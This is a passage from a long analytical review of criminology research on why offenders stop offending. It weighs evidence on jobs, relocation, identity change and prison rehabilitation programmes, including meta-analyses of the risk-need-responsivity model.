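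Most of the men lost their jobs soon after the six months. Those who kept working offended a little less, by about 2.4 percentage points a month, but Skardhamar and Savolainen could not tell whether working caused this or whether the men who kept their jobs had already changed the most.

Norway has generous welfare benefits, so men there may be able to put off looking for work until their lives are more settled. In the United States, where a released prisoner may need money at once or have to find work as a condition of parole, jobs might come earlier in the process of giving up crime. *Work and Crime for Young People* (Lee, 2019), a student paper, partly tests this with monthly data from the same study of serious young offenders that Sweeten and colleagues analysed. Crimes committed for money fell a good deal before these young people started work and did not fall further afterwards. Offending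 also rose sharply just before they left jobs, which suggests that trouble elsewhere in their lives was causing them to lose the work.

The timing evidence could understate the effect of jobs. A man who knows that a decent job is available might stop stealing in order to get it, so the prospect of work would have reduced his offending before he started work. Assigning jobs at random helps to show whether better access to them reduces crime.

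Researchers have tested community job programmes in several experiments, with mostly disappointing results. A 2005 meta-analysis by Christy Visher and colleagues, which Skardhamar and Savolainen summarise, pooled eight experiments and found an average effect on recidivism close to zero. Only one of the eight reported a statistically significant reduction.

In 2000, Christopher Uggen published a reanalysis of the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the 1970s that randomly assigned people to a subsidised job or a comparison group. The programme did not reduce crime among the offenders as a whole, but Uggen found a difference by age. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, those aged 27 and over were significantly less likely to report crime and arrest if they had received a job offer. Younger participants showed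 no significant effect.

Because the offer was randomly assigned, motivation does not explain the difference between older people who received it and those who did not, but random assignment does not explain why age should matter. Older offenders may be readier to change, in which case a job helps people who already want to stop do so. They may also have more to gain from steady pay, or fewer friends still committing crimes.

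The age split may also be partly due to chance, because researchers who divide a null result by age, sex, race and drug use may well find a spurious benefit in one subgroup. In *Revisiting the relationship between age, employment, and recidivism*, Nguyen, Thomas and Tostlebe reanalysed data from Supported Work and three other employment programmes. They closely reproduced Uggen's figures, but found that the age difference in Supported Work was statistically significant only at the three-year follow-up. This makes the cut-off of 27 a poor basis for deciding who should get a job.

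Another programme, the Center for Employment Opportunities in New York, offered temporary paid work to people leaving prison. The research organisation MDRC ran a trial of the programme and reported in 2012 that it reduced recidivism, mainly among people who joined soon after release. But another MDRC trial of temporary jobs for former prisoners, in four Midwestern cities, found no such benefit. A job may help most in the first weeks after prison, though this too is a subgroup result.

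These trials tested short, subsidised jobs, which participants may see as more like a punishment than a career. A permanent job with a good employer could do more. But the best-designed studies provide little evidence that desistance usually begins because someone gets a job. Work may help some people continue desisting once they have begun.

### Moving away

Many people who leave prison go back to the same friends and the neighbourhood where they got into trouble. Moving elsewhere could break those connections, but people who choose to move may be the most determined to change. To separate the effect of moving from the effect of that determination, the sociologist David Kirk used Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005.

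Hurricane Katrina destroyed so much housing that many people released from prison afterwards could not go home even if they wanted to. Kirk compared people released before and after the storm to separate the effect of moving from the motives of those who moved. In a 2009 study, he found that people who settled in a different parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) were substantially less likely to be back in prison within a year. In a 2012 follow-up, he still found a difference after three years, so moving did not merely delay their return.

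Kirk's hurricane study is better evidence of cause than anything available for marriage, because the storm forced people to move whether or not they were ready to reform. It also suggests that a change of surroundings can reduce reimprisonment even among people who had not already decided to stop offending. But the storm disrupted policing, courts and the job market as well as housing, and Kirk had to assume that his comparisons accounted for this. Return to prison also depends on parole officers, who may have been stricter in some parishes than in others.

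The result also does not show which part of moving helped, because people who moved left behind former companions, familiar places to commit crimes and police who knew them by sight, all at once. Some also left behind parents or partners who might have kept them out of trouble. A scheme that pays people to relocate after prison would attract volunteers who want to leave, and the effect on them could be larger or smaller than on people forced out by a flood.

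## Change of identity as a cause of desistance

Some people keep offending after they marry or find steady work, while others stop without either. Identity theorists explain the difference by how offenders see themselves. On their view, a warehouse job helps a man who no longer wants to be a thief, but if he still thinks of himself as one, he may use the job to steal. If they are right, what people want matters more to desistance than Sampson and Laub's theory of informal social control implies.

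### Maruna's redemption script

Maruna's *Making Good* (2001) compared the life stories of ex-prisoners in Liverpool who had stopped offending with those of ex-prisoners who had not. *The Liverpool Desistance Study and probation practice* (Maruna, Porter and Carvalho, 2004) reports that the two groups had similar histories. Their members were about 30, had spent about three years in prison, and had typically been first arrested at 15. Those in the desisting group had been trying to go straight for at least a year, while the others admitted that they were still committing crimes and had no immediate plans to stop.

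The interviewees told their life stories as if writing an autobiography. Two graduate students then coded parts of the transcripts for themes such as excuses and a sense of control, without knowing who was speaking.

The active offenders told what Maruna called a "condemnation script", in which they were doomed to go on as they were. A 33-year-old heroin dealer said he had resigned himself to being an addict until he died. The two groups differed most when asked what they expected their lives to be like in five or ten years. Active offenders could hardly answer. A surprising number hoped to win the lottery, which suggests they saw the future as a matter of luck.

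The desisting group told their life stories as a "redemption script". They admitted their crimes but said the person who committed them was not the "real me". They found a use for the wasted years, for instance by warning a brother's children not to make the same mistakes. They also described going straight as a way to defy a system meant to keep them trapped, so a lifelong rebel could stop offending without feeling he had given in.

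Maruna and colleagues thought that active offenders were often more realistic than those who had desisted, and that desisting may require "positive illusions". On this account, a man who stops offending revises his view of his past more than his present self, deciding that he was decent all along, even if nobody had noticed. In *Lived desistance*, a study of women who had stopped offending, many participants returned to an identity they had actually had before.

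### Giordano's hooks for change

Giordano, Cernkovich and Rudolph (2002), in *Gender, Crime, and Desistance*, followed a group of seriously delinquent American girls, and boys with similar records, into adulthood. Neither attachment to a spouse nor a stable job had a strong relationship with desistance in either sex. The researchers turned to the participants' life histories, many of them more than 100 pages long, and proposed that desistance involves four changes in a person's thinking:

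1. The person becomes open to change in general.
2. The person becomes receptive to a particular "hook for change", such as a job or a partner, and comes to see it as incompatible with crime.
3. The person imagines and starts to build a conventional "replacement self".
4. The person stops seeing crime as attractive, or even as relevant to his or her life.

Suppose a burglar gets tired of prison and then meets a woman he wants to marry. To stop burgling, he has to conclude that he can't be both her husband and a burglar, because he could love her and still burgle houses to buy her presents. In time he comes to think of himself as a family man and of burglary as something other people do.

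Giordano and colleagues expect a man's replacement self to restrain him even when his wife isn't there, and perhaps after a divorce. There is less reason to expect this under Sampson and Laub's theory, in which the desire to offend is fairly constant and the amount of control varies. The rise in convictions after divorce is some evidence that many marriages do not produce such a lasting change.

### Paternoster and Bushway's feared self

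Giordano and her colleagues say little about what makes someone open to change. In *Desistance and the Feared Self*, Paternoster and Bushway (2009) propose that a person keeps his identity as an offender as long as crime seems to do him more good than harm. He can ignore much of the harm by treating each failure as separate bad luck, such as the police happening to pass by, the stolen goods turning out to be worth little, or his girlfriend leaving him for someone else while he was in prison.

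Desistance begins when an offender sees his failures as connected, blames himself for them and expects more of the same. Paternoster and Bushway call this a "crystallization of discontent". He then pictures a "feared self", such as a homeless addict who never sees his children, and decides to change so that he doesn't become that person. Fear prompts the change, but to sustain it he also needs a "possible self", a picture of someone he would like to be.

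His tastes and friendships change after that. Employers and potential partners notice and become more willing to take a chance on him. A job and a marriage help but aren't essential, since a determined man can live with relatives and get by on casual work. The theory doesn't explain why he begins to see his failures as connected at 28 and not at 24.

### Whether the new identity comes before the job and the marriage

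Maruna interviewed people who had already stopped or had not, so his comparison reveals little about the order in which things happened. The other theories disagree about it:

| Theory | What starts desistance | When a new identity appears |
|---|---|---|
| Informal social control | A new tie, such as a job or marriage | Later, if at all |
| Hooks for change | Openness to change, followed by a hook | After the hook, and partly because of it |
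| Feared self | Discontent and a decision to change | Before the job or marriage |

The last two theories are closer than they appear in the table, because Giordano and colleagues accept that a person must have some alternative self in mind from early on, at least as a possibility. But the two theories have very different practical implications. If Paternoster and Bushway are right, job programmes are mostly wasted on people who have not yet decided to change, and may even delay that decision by making a criminal life more bearable. If Giordano and colleagues are right, the offer of a job may help someone who is merely open to change to form a new identity.

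In *Value orientations, life transitions, and desistance*, Thomas, Nguyen and Jackson (2023) tested whether changes in values come before or after relationships and jobs, using the same study of serious young offenders that Sweeten and colleagues had analysed. They compared each person at different times. Changes in prosocial values, roughly a commitment to conventional and law-abiding conduct, predicted changes in the chances of entering a serious relationship or finding work, but relationships and jobs did not predict changes in values. High or rising prosocial values also helped explain changes in offending among people who had neither a partner nor a job, while marrying or moving in with a partner was not associated with offending.

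This is the best evidence so far that internal change often comes first, and it counts against the view that relationships and jobs usually start the process. It helps less in deciding between Giordano and Paternoster, who both expect some inner change before the job or the partner. Values are also not quite the same as identity, since a young man can come to believe stealing is wrong while still thinking of himself as a thief.

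Fathers' arrests, however, fell only once the pregnancy had begun, so whatever changed in these men seems to have changed after that. Paternoster and Bushway could reply that news of the pregnancy brings on the feared self, because a man can now imagine his child visiting him in prison. That may well be true, but then the pregnancy started the change of identity, which brings their theory much closer to Giordano's.

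Sometimes a hook comes before any openness to change. For *Post-Release Success among Paroled Lifers*, Liem and Garcin (2014) interviewed Boston-area men who had served life sentences for homicide. One had joined prison courses only to improve his chances of parole. He scored well in a high school equivalency exam, began to think he could manage college, and then started to recognise himself in what the courses taught. But some men who became fathers after their release said they had changed before they met their partners.

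In these men's accounts, a new identity sometimes comes first and sometimes comes later, so the claim that it must come first is too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people rarely make good use of a job or a relationship unless they have some wish to change.

### The argument that identity change causes desistance

Even if a change of identity usually comes before a job or marriage, it might not be what reduces offending. The argument that it is needs four premises:

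1. People who stop offending see themselves differently from people who go on.
2. What they tell interviewers is what they really think of themselves.
3. They came to see themselves this way before they stopped offending.
4. Nothing else, such as getting older, produced both the new identity and the fall in offending.

The Liverpool study supports the first premise, and its coding was blind, so the coders are unlikely to have found the difference just because they expected it. McMahon and Jump's *Starting to stop*, a study of 21 young offenders, also supports it. Desistance was less likely among those who told a condemnation script and among those who had no hook for change.

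But the Liverpool sample was small and consisted of extreme cases. Maruna and colleagues concede that the vast majority of the ex-prisoners they met were neither clearly desisting nor clearly persisting. The way they chose the two groups also explains some of the difference between the groups. They picked active offenders who had no plans to stop, so it is not surprising that these people struggled to describe a different future.

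Other researchers have interviewed only people who had stopped offending. *Religiously motivated desistance* (2015) is a study of 25 such men who credited Christianity with the change. Their stories included a feared self, but their versions of the condemnation and redemption scripts differed radically from those in earlier research. Both findings are hard to interpret without a comparison group.

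Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who leave prison resolve to become someone new, that 30 of the 100 stop offending, and that the resolution has no effect on who stops. A researcher who interviews only the 30 will hear 27 of them describe this resolution, and may well conclude that it made them stop, even though 63 of the 70 who went back to crime had made it too.

Liem and Richardson (2014), in *The role of transformation narratives in desistance among released lifers*, found roughly this pattern when they interviewed 67 people who had served life sentences, some on parole and some back in prison. Almost all, including those who had gone on offending, described a transformation, with a good core self and a wish to help others. Unlike in Liverpool, this story did not distinguish the two groups.

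Parole may explain part of the contrast. Nearly all of these people had needed to persuade a parole board to release them, and a prisoner who could not describe how he had changed would probably still have been in prison. Because nearly everyone in the sample could give such a description, it does little to distinguish those who will succeed from those who will fail. The result doesn't refute Maruna's theory, but a convincing story of transformation is weak evidence about a person who has been through a process that rewards such stories.

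That also bears on the second premise, that people tell interviewers what they really think. Former prisoners have plenty of reasons to present themselves well. Rusu (2022) interviewed five released murderers over two years and found that they were negotiating an ethical identity in the interview itself, partly by ranking other crimes as worse than their own. Some former prisoners also tell their story as part of their job. In Liem and Garcin's study, nearly half of the men who had stayed out worked in counselling, many of them drawing on their own past to help others. Only 8% of those back in prison had done such work.

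The premise requires people to believe their stories sincerely, but the stories need not be accurate. A man's belief that he was always decent underneath could keep him out of trouble even if it is false, as Maruna's remark about positive illusions suggests. A story may also help people without explaining why its teller stopped offending. Maruna's more recent *Redeeming desistance* proposes that redemption scripts could serve a social movement led by people who have been through the justice system, because such stories inspire hope and action.

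Interviews provide the weakest evidence for the third premise, which is about timing. If a man who has been out of trouble for a year is asked why, he will look for a reason, and a change of heart makes a better story than a gradual loss of interest. He may also not have stopped for good. Kazemian (2015), in *Straight Lives*, warns that short observation periods tend to capture temporary lulls in offending.

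Researchers can avoid the problem of hindsight by recording how people see themselves and later checking whether they reoffended. LeBel and colleagues did this with 130 male property offenders in England, whom researchers had interviewed in the 1990s and followed up about ten years later. Men with a more hopeful or conventional outlook, such as those who saw themselves as family men, had fewer problems after release, and men with fewer problems were less likely to return to crime. According to Weaver, LeBel and colleagues concluded that a change of outlook may come before changes in a person's circumstances. But the effect of outlook was indirect. It seems to have helped the men avoid practical difficulties, so a man with the right outlook but nowhere to live might not have benefited much.

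Rocque, Posick and Paternoster, in *Identities through Time*, surveyed the same people repeatedly and found that offending declined as their identities improved, after adjusting for other influences. This is better evidence than a life story told afterwards, because participants did not have to recall how they saw themselves years earlier. It is still uncertain which change came first. Someone who has stopped stealing has good reason to think better of himself, so better conduct could also improve identity. Even closely spaced interviews may not show the order. Opsal interviewed 43 women just after they left prison and again about three months later, and could not tell whether the job or the new identity had come first.

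Following the same people over time also partly helps with the fourth premise. As in the studies of marriage, comparing people with themselves rules out lifelong differences between people as an explanation, but not other changes over the same years. Leaving a gang, for example, could improve both a man's conduct and his opinion of himself. Researchers can't assign identities or marriages at random to rule out such causes.

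The long-term studies answer the objection about hindsight fairly well, and they make it likely that how people see themselves helps to predict whether they will stop offending. They are less convincing as evidence that a change of identity causes people to stop. Such a change probably reduces offending for some people, but none of these studies shows how large the effect is.

### How much the offender chooses

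The dispute about order is partly about human agency, a person's capacity to direct his own life. Paternoster and Bushway require an agent to act for a purpose, plan ahead, monitor his own conduct and have some power to get what he intends. They think nobody desists for long without exercising this kind of agency, however many advantages he has.

In 2003, Laub and Sampson wrote that the men in the Gluecks' study who desisted took an active part in the decision to give up crime. In the same book, they wrote that desistance by default, in which a man stops offending without realising it, fitted their data best. These claims are hard to reconcile if agency requires a conscious plan. They later defined agency as intentional action that may or may not come with a change of identity.

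Under that definition, evidence that people decide to stop offending is not enough to show that their identity has changed. One of the Glueck men, Michael, joined the military because he expected to fall in with his old gang if he went back to his street corner. The future he wanted to avoid looks like Paternoster and Bushway's feared self. But he may still have seen himself as the sort of person who would get into trouble on that corner, and stayed away for that reason.

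Giordano and colleagues think that agency matters most for people who are neither very advantaged nor very disadvantaged. Someone with money, a loving family and a good job offer will probably stop offending without much effort, while effort may not be enough for someone who has none of these. Paternoster and Bushway disagree and think that determination may matter most for people who have little else. Weaver describes a study by King of 20 people on probation that complicates both views. The probationers revised their goals as they learned which jobs and roles were open to them, so what they wanted depended partly on what they thought they could get.

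The released lifers provide the most direct evidence on agency. Liem and Richardson found that a sense of agency was a key difference between those on parole and those back in prison. Liem and Garcin, drawing on the same wider project, interviewed 28 men who were out and 36 who had gone back, and looked for self-efficacy, the belief that one can manage one's own life. Eight of the men outside showed little of it, and ten of the men in prison showed a lot. Predicting success from self-efficacy would therefore have been correct for about 46 of the 64 men, compared with 36 for predicting that everyone would go back.

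That is a real difference, but the researchers measured self-efficacy after they knew who had returned to prison. A man in prison has little control over his life and is likely to report that. He also has an incentive to blame the economy or his parole officer for his return, while a man who has stayed out has an incentive to credit himself. Liem and Garcin acknowledge that imprisonment may have shaped the answers.

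Staying out of prison is also not the same as desisting. One man with a strong sense of control was back in prison because he had visited his brother without telling his parole officer. Another, who had been free for two years and showed little sense of control, admitted to regularly using and selling drugs. Researchers could learn more by measuring self-efficacy before release and tracking new crimes separately from breaches of parole.

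## What rehabilitation programmes do and how much they reduce reoffending

Researchers can assign prisoners to rehabilitation programmes at random, so trials of these programmes can avoid the selection effects that make marriage, work and self-image hard to study. But a trial tests one course in one place with one set of staff, and much of the argument about rehabilitation is over whether a good result will hold elsewhere.

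### "Nothing works" and the reply to it

In 1974 the American sociologist Robert Martinson published "What Works?", a review of evaluations of prison and probation programmes. He concluded that, with few exceptions, the programmes had no appreciable effect on reoffending. Readers shortened this to "nothing works". According to Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, an essay defending research on criminal justice, Martinson's article spread doubt that anything other than prison could work.

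The slogan went further than the evidence. Martinson had allowed that some programmes might be working but that the research was too poor to detect it. A trial can miss a real benefit. In the earlier example with 300 people in each group, an odds ratio of 0.75 was not statistically significant. Martinson later retreated, as Stevenson (2023) notes in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*. By 1979 he accepted that some programmes did reduce recidivism, but this change of view never became as well known as the slogan.

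The most influential reply came from two Canadian psychologists, Don Andrews and James Bonta. In an interview for Justice Trends' *What works in rehabilitation*, Bonta recalls that they were reacting to the punitive mood of the 1980s and to a growing acceptance that nothing works. With colleagues, they published their answer in 1990. It became the risk-need-responsivity model, which advises staff to treat higher-risk people, target the causes of their offending and fit the method to how they learn. Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024), in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*, set out its three principles:

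- Risk: people who are more likely to reoffend should get more intensive treatment, and people at low risk should get little or none.
- Need: treatment should aim at "criminogenic needs", meaning changeable things about a person or his life that predict offending.
- Responsivity: treatment should use methods that teach new ways of thinking and behaving through practice and example. Staff should also adapt it to the individual, for instance to his motivation or how well he reads.

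Andrews and Bonta listed eight main predictors of crime. One, a criminal record, cannot change. The other seven are an antisocial personality pattern, attitudes that favour crime, criminal friends, family problems, poor use of leisure, trouble at school or work, and substance abuse. A programme can therefore follow their model by treating an addiction or providing leisure activities, as well as by trying to change what a person wants.

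Under the model, a 24-year-old with nine convictions who burgles houses with two friends to pay for heroin would get a long programme that dealt with his drug use, his friends and his excuses for stealing. Little of it would address his low self-esteem, which is not on the list. A woman with a steady job who has shoplifted once would get very little treatment. One reason for the difference is that a programme with the same odds ratio prevents more reoffending where the base rate is higher.

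Critics doubt that the eight predictors suit women as well as men. Summers, Pemberton and Long (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Interventions for Criminal Justice-involved Women*, argue that the list leaves out abuse, which often helps explain why women offend. In their meta-analysis of 71 interventions, those designed for women were up to 42% more effective than gender-neutral ones. This comparison is between different studies, so other differences between the programmes could account for some of the gap.

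The main rival is the Good Lives Model, which the psychologists Tony Ward and Claire Stewart proposed in 2003. It is based on the idea that everyone wants much the same basic goods, such as friendship, independence, peace of mind and being good at something, and that crime is a harmful way of pursuing them. The young burglar may get companionship from his two friends and some pride from being good at breaking in. A Good Lives programme would help him plan a life with both, obtained legally, perhaps through a trade, and would treat his addiction as an obstacle to that plan. Its supporters think that offenders are more likely to cooperate with a plan for something they want than with a list of risks to avoid.

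This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that people who desist often picture a better future self. But in *Significantly off target*, a defence of the rival risk-need-responsivity model, which they did not develop, McGuire, Seto and colleagues report very little evidence that Good Lives programmes produce good outcomes. They also complain that the Good Lives model has too many variables for the data to test it properly. Good Lives programmes may still work, since good trials are lacking.

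### Inside a programme

A cognitive behavioural programme is structured training in noticing and changing the thoughts that lead to offending. One British version, Enhanced Thinking Skills, consists of 20 two-hour sessions, according to CrimeSolutions. Programmes differ, but a session on anger with eight prisoners and two facilitators might go like this:

1. The men report on their homework, which was to write down one occasion that week when they nearly lost their temper.
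2. One man describes the fight that got him convicted. A stranger in a pub knocked his arm and spilled his drink. A facilitator draws columns on a board for what happened, what he thought, what he felt and what he did. Under "thought" the man puts "he's trying to make me look stupid".
3. The group tests that thought. The pub was crowded and the stranger had his back turned, so it may have been an accident.
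4. The men list other things he could have done, such as asking for another drink or walking away, and what would probably have followed from each.
5. He acts out the scene with another prisoner playing the stranger. The others comment, and he tries again with the stranger being ruder.
6. Everyone gets the same task for next week: catch one hostile thought on the wing and write down another explanation.

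The exercise is meant to teach the man to pause before he responds to an event with a punch. It doesn't have to change what he cares about. He may still want people to respect him, and may still think that some people deserve to be hit, but he has practised pausing long enough to notice that the person in front of him probably doesn't deserve it, or that the fight will put him in prison for two years.

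A therapeutic community is far more intensive. Prisoners, usually with drug problems, live together in a separate unit for months. They help run it, hold frequent group meetings and challenge each other's behaviour. The Amity programme in an American men's prison lasted a year. Challenge to Change, in a women's prison, was planned to last six months, with activities four hours a day, five days a week.

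Prison education ranges from basic reading to vocational courses and university degrees. It addresses crime less directly. The hope is that a qualification will help a released prisoner find work, and perhaps that being good at something lawful will change how he sees himself.

### What the meta-analyses found

The optimistic case for cognitive behavioural programmes rests largely on a 2005 meta-analysis by Nana Landenberger and Mark Lipsey, which McGuire and colleagues summarise along with a later version. The 2005 analysis covered 58 studies, 19 of them randomised, in prisons and in the community. About a year after the programme, recidivism was about a quarter lower among treated people than in the comparison groups. The average odds ratio was 1.53 for not reoffending, which is equivalent to 0.65 (1 / 1.53) for reoffending, the form used here.

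The estimated fall in reoffending was much larger for programmes with the best combination of features, from 40% to 19%. I don't think a prison could count on a reduction that large.

Researchers tend to overestimate the effect of programme features when they use the same studies both to identify which features went with success and to estimate how large that effect is.

In *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021) included only randomised trials of programmes delivered in prisons and jails. They found 29 trials, with 9,443 participants. The pooled odds ratio for reoffending was 0.72. When they left out trials with fewer than 50 people in the treatment group, it rose to 0.87, and the confidence interval no longer excluded 1.

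The table converts the main results into reoffending rates, assuming that 40% of people would reoffend without the programme. That was the average rate in Landenberger and Lipsey's comparison groups, and Beaudry and colleagues give a range of a third to a half for the two years after prison. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Programmes and evidence | Odds ratio | Reoffending rate, if 40% without treatment |
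|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural, prison and community, 58 studies (Landenberger and Lipsey) | 0.65 | 30% |
| Psychological, in prison, 29 randomised trials (Beaudry and colleagues) | 0.72 (0.56–0.92) | 32% (27–38%) |
| The same, without the small trials | 0.87 (0.68–1.11) | 37% (31–43%) |
| The same, only trials that treated at least 100 people | 0.90 (0.71–1.14) | 38% (32–43%) |
| Cognitive behavioural, in prison, six larger trials | 1.00 (0.69–1.44) | 40% (32–49%) |
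| Therapeutic communities, in prison, two larger trials | 0.64 (0.46–0.91) | 30% (23–38%) |

An odds ratio of 0.87 would mean about one fewer reoffender for every 30 people treated. That could still be worth paying for, since a short group course is cheap and Beaudry and colleagues cite an estimate that reoffending costs the United Kingdom more than £18.1 billion a year. But the interval also includes no benefit and a small increase in reoffending.

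The result for cognitive behavioural programmes conflicts less with Landenberger and Lipsey than it appears to. It rests on six trials, and its interval runs from a fall in reoffending of about eight percentage points to a rise of nine. Landenberger and Lipsey's figure of 0.65 lies just outside that interval, and their studies also included programmes in the community. Beaudry and colleagues suggest that prison courses may fail because people get no further support on release, when they face problems with housing, work and money that a thinking skills course does not solve.

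The therapeutic community result is the most encouraging in the table, but it comes from only two trials, with outcome data on 576 men and 370 women. In the Amity trial, 42% of the men who went on to aftercare in the community returned to custody, compared with 86% of those who did not. The aftercare may not have caused this difference, because it was voluntary and the men who chose it may have been the most determined to stay out.

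Help around the time of release has not clearly worked better than courses in prison. *Reentry Programs for Adult Male Offender Recidivism and Reintegration* (Berghuis, 2018) pooled nine randomised trials of programmes that prepare men for the move from prison to the community. The odds ratio for rearrest was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.07). At the same base rate of 40%, rearrest would fall to 37%.

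Koehler and Lösel (2025) combined 53 meta-analyses in *A meta-evaluative synthesis of the effects of custodial and community-based offender rehabilitation*. On average, treatment reduced reoffending both in custody and in the community. The reduction was larger in the community for most groups, but people with drug or alcohol problems did better when treated in prison. Results in custody were also more consistent. Koehler suggests in LSE's *How can offender rehabilitation help address prison overcrowding?* (2024) that community staff have more freedom to adapt a programme to the person, while prison staff can supervise its delivery more closely.

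This supports the idea that the setting matters, but people were not randomly assigned to prison or probation. Courts send different kinds of people to each, and the programmes differ too. A synthesis of meta-analyses also has the faults of the studies it includes, so its broad positive average does not outweigh the weaker results from large randomised trials.

The Mackinac Center, an American think tank, reports a meta-analysis in which taking part in prison education was associated with a 14.8% lower likelihood of recidivism. The figure was 11.3% in the highest-quality papers and about 7% in studies published since 2010. The Center treats these figures as percentage points, which would mean 70 to 150 fewer people returning to prison for every 1,000 who take part. On that reading, the newer studies imply that a recidivism rate of 40% would fall to about 33%.

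The Center suggests that the effect may have shrunk because prisons extended education to less interested people. If so, keen students may benefit more, or the older studies may have partly measured how keen the students were. Randomised trials do little to settle this. Among the larger trials in Beaudry and colleagues' review, the odds ratio for educational and vocational programmes was 1.11, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.20, which is wide enough to include either a large reduction or a large increase in reoffending.

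### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the comparison group. The Vera Institute of Justice, an American research and reform organisation, found that prisoners in New York State who enrolled in college were 66% less likely to be reconvicted. If 40% would otherwise have been reconvicted, a 66% reduction would bring that below 14%, a much larger fall than any in the randomised trials. The economist Jennifer Doleac called the study "research malpractice". She objected to its matched comparison group, according to Vital City's *What We're Reading*.

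Matching pairs each student with a prisoner of similar age, record and sentence who did not enrol. It does not account for motivation, and applying for a degree course is itself a sign of motivation. Vera replied that it had used the best method available. Even if that is true, the method can still badly overstate the effect.

However, Landenberger and Lipsey found no significant difference between the results of their 19 randomised trials and 39 non-randomised studies. With so few studies, they could have missed a moderate difference, but probably not one big enough for weak designs to account for the whole effect.

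Randomised trials can also be biased. Of the 9,443 people in Beaudry and colleagues' review, only 6,528 had outcome data. The largest trial, of a 36-session thinking skills course in Canada, assigned 4,072 men to groups and had outcomes for about half of them. If the men with missing outcomes differ between the groups, the remaining men are no longer comparable. Beaudry and colleagues judged that only two of the studies had a low risk of bias.

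The measured effect may also depend on what the comparison group receives. Among the larger trials, the odds ratio was 0.97 when the comparison group got the prison's usual services and 0.74 when its members were on a waiting list. Fazel and colleagues suggest that people left waiting may feel neglected or resentful and do worse, which would make the programme look better. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

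Small-study effects are easier to see in these data. The benefit shrank steadily as Beaudry and colleagues removed smaller trials, and a statistical correction for missing studies gave an odds ratio of 0.86, close to the result for larger trials. Whatever the cause, the figure for larger trials is the better guide for a prison service that wants to treat thousands of people.

Programmes also tend to show larger effects when their inventors evaluate them. Multisystemic Therapy, which works with young offenders, their families and their friends, produced large reductions in recidivism in four randomised trials, all run by its originator. Stevenson contrasts these with a later meta-analysis of 15 trials, which found a small average effect that fell to nearly zero after adjustment for unpublished results. Developers may deliver a programme more carefully than anyone else, which would make their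 results genuine but hard for others to repeat.

A programme's results can change even when the same organisation expands it. One programme in Chicago taught teenage boys to slow down and think before reacting, much as in the session described above. In a randomised study, it reduced arrests for violent crime by 45–50%, but its effect on later groups was close to zero. The researchers thought that the quality of the counsellors might have declined as the programme grew. *The Case for Optimism* takes this as a reason to study staffing and training rather than give up on such programmes. That is fair, but prisons have to recruit ordinary counsellors, so a method that works only with exceptional ones is of limited use to them.

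### The dispute over risk, need and responsivity

Many prison and probation services say they follow the risk-need-responsivity model because it is evidence-based. Fazel and colleagues tested that claim by reviewing 26 meta-analyses, which drew on at least 450 studies. They found inconsistent support for the model's principles and judged most of the evidence to be low quality. None of the reviews of the risk principle scored more than 2 out of 7 on their quality scale.

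They were especially concerned that the model's developers, Andrews, Bonta and their colleagues, wrote much of the research supporting it. Some of the developers also reportedly receive royalties from the risk assessment tools that go with the model, which their articles did not disclose. Reviews with links to the developers reported larger effects than independent ones. For programmes that targeted criminogenic needs, one linked review reported an odds ratio of 2.7 in favour of treatment, while an independent review reported 1.6.

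The risk principle also depends on identifying who is high-risk. Fazel and colleagues found that risk assessment tools had an average accuracy score of 0.64 after studies by the tools' developers were excluded. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, a tool with that score would rate the reoffender as higher-risk 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Their most important criticism is that the evidence may not show what causes reoffending to fall. Reviewers usually compare studies of programmes that follow the principles with studies of programmes that don't, and the two sets may also differ in country, participants, length and quality of staff. Similarly, a factor can predict crime without causing it. If a man has criminal friends because he commits crimes, finding him new friends may do little to stop him offending.

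McGuire and colleagues reply that Fazel and colleagues reached a negative conclusion from mostly positive results. All 32 odds ratios in the review favoured the model, and 24 were statistically significant. They also object that some of the tests did not properly test the model. The need principle concerns things that treatment can change, but one of the tools in the review relies on facts such as age and criminal history, which treatment cannot alter.

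In a later article, *Risk, Need, and Responsivity (RNR) Works*, McGuire, Seto and colleagues (2026) add that the search missed 14 relevant reviews, all supportive. They stress that the principles should work best together. In a graph adapted from Bonta and Andrews's textbook, recidivism falls slightly when a programme follows one principle, by more than 15% when it follows two and by more than 25% when it follows all three.

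The objection about the need principle is a good one, and Fazel and colleagues did not really test whether targeting criminogenic needs works better than targeting something else. The count of 32 favourable results is less persuasive. Many of the reviews share the same studies, so the results are not 32 separate confirmations. If those studies are biased towards positive results, counting them repeatedly will not remove the bias. Some of the results also concern which groups are more likely to drop out rather than whether adapting a programme helps them. The graph comes from the developers and compares programmes that may differ in many ways besides the number of principles they follow.

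McGuire and colleagues also ask what services should do instead. They borrow the example of a cancer conference where someone proposes stopping a treatment until more is known, without saying what patients should receive in the meantime. This is a reasonable argument for a service that already uses the model to keep it, since no rival has better evidence, but it is a weaker argument for telling the public that the model is known to reduce crime by a quarter.

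### Whether limited programmes can produce lasting change

Stevenson, a law professor and economist, thinks the disappointing results have a deeper cause than poor delivery. She argues that most limited interventions in criminal justice have little or no lasting effect, and that those that work in one place usually fail elsewhere. She compares a person's situation to an orange in a bowl, which rolls back down when you push it up the side and let go. A course may teach a released prisoner some skills but leave his debts, neighbourhood and criminal record unchanged.

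Stevenson's broadest evidence is a 2006 survey by David Farrington and Brandon Welsh of 122 randomised trials, each with at least 100 participants. Only 29 trials (24%) found a statistically significant benefit. The results were in the right direction in 77 (63%), which she describes as better than a coin flip, but not by much.

These results are more encouraging than they seem. If none of the programmes had any effect, about 61 trials would have shown less reoffending in the treated group by chance, and only about three would have found a statistically significant benefit. The survey also combined counselling and job training with boot camps, police patrols and prison visits meant to frighten teenagers, so its results don't measure the effect of rehabilitation alone.

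Stevenson points out that even if each trial had only a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile benefit, about 40% of trials should have succeeded. This assumes every programme worked. If slightly more than half worked and the rest did nothing, about 24% of trials should have produced significant results, which is what the survey found. But researchers often leave null results unpublished, so the true success rate may be lower than the survey suggests.

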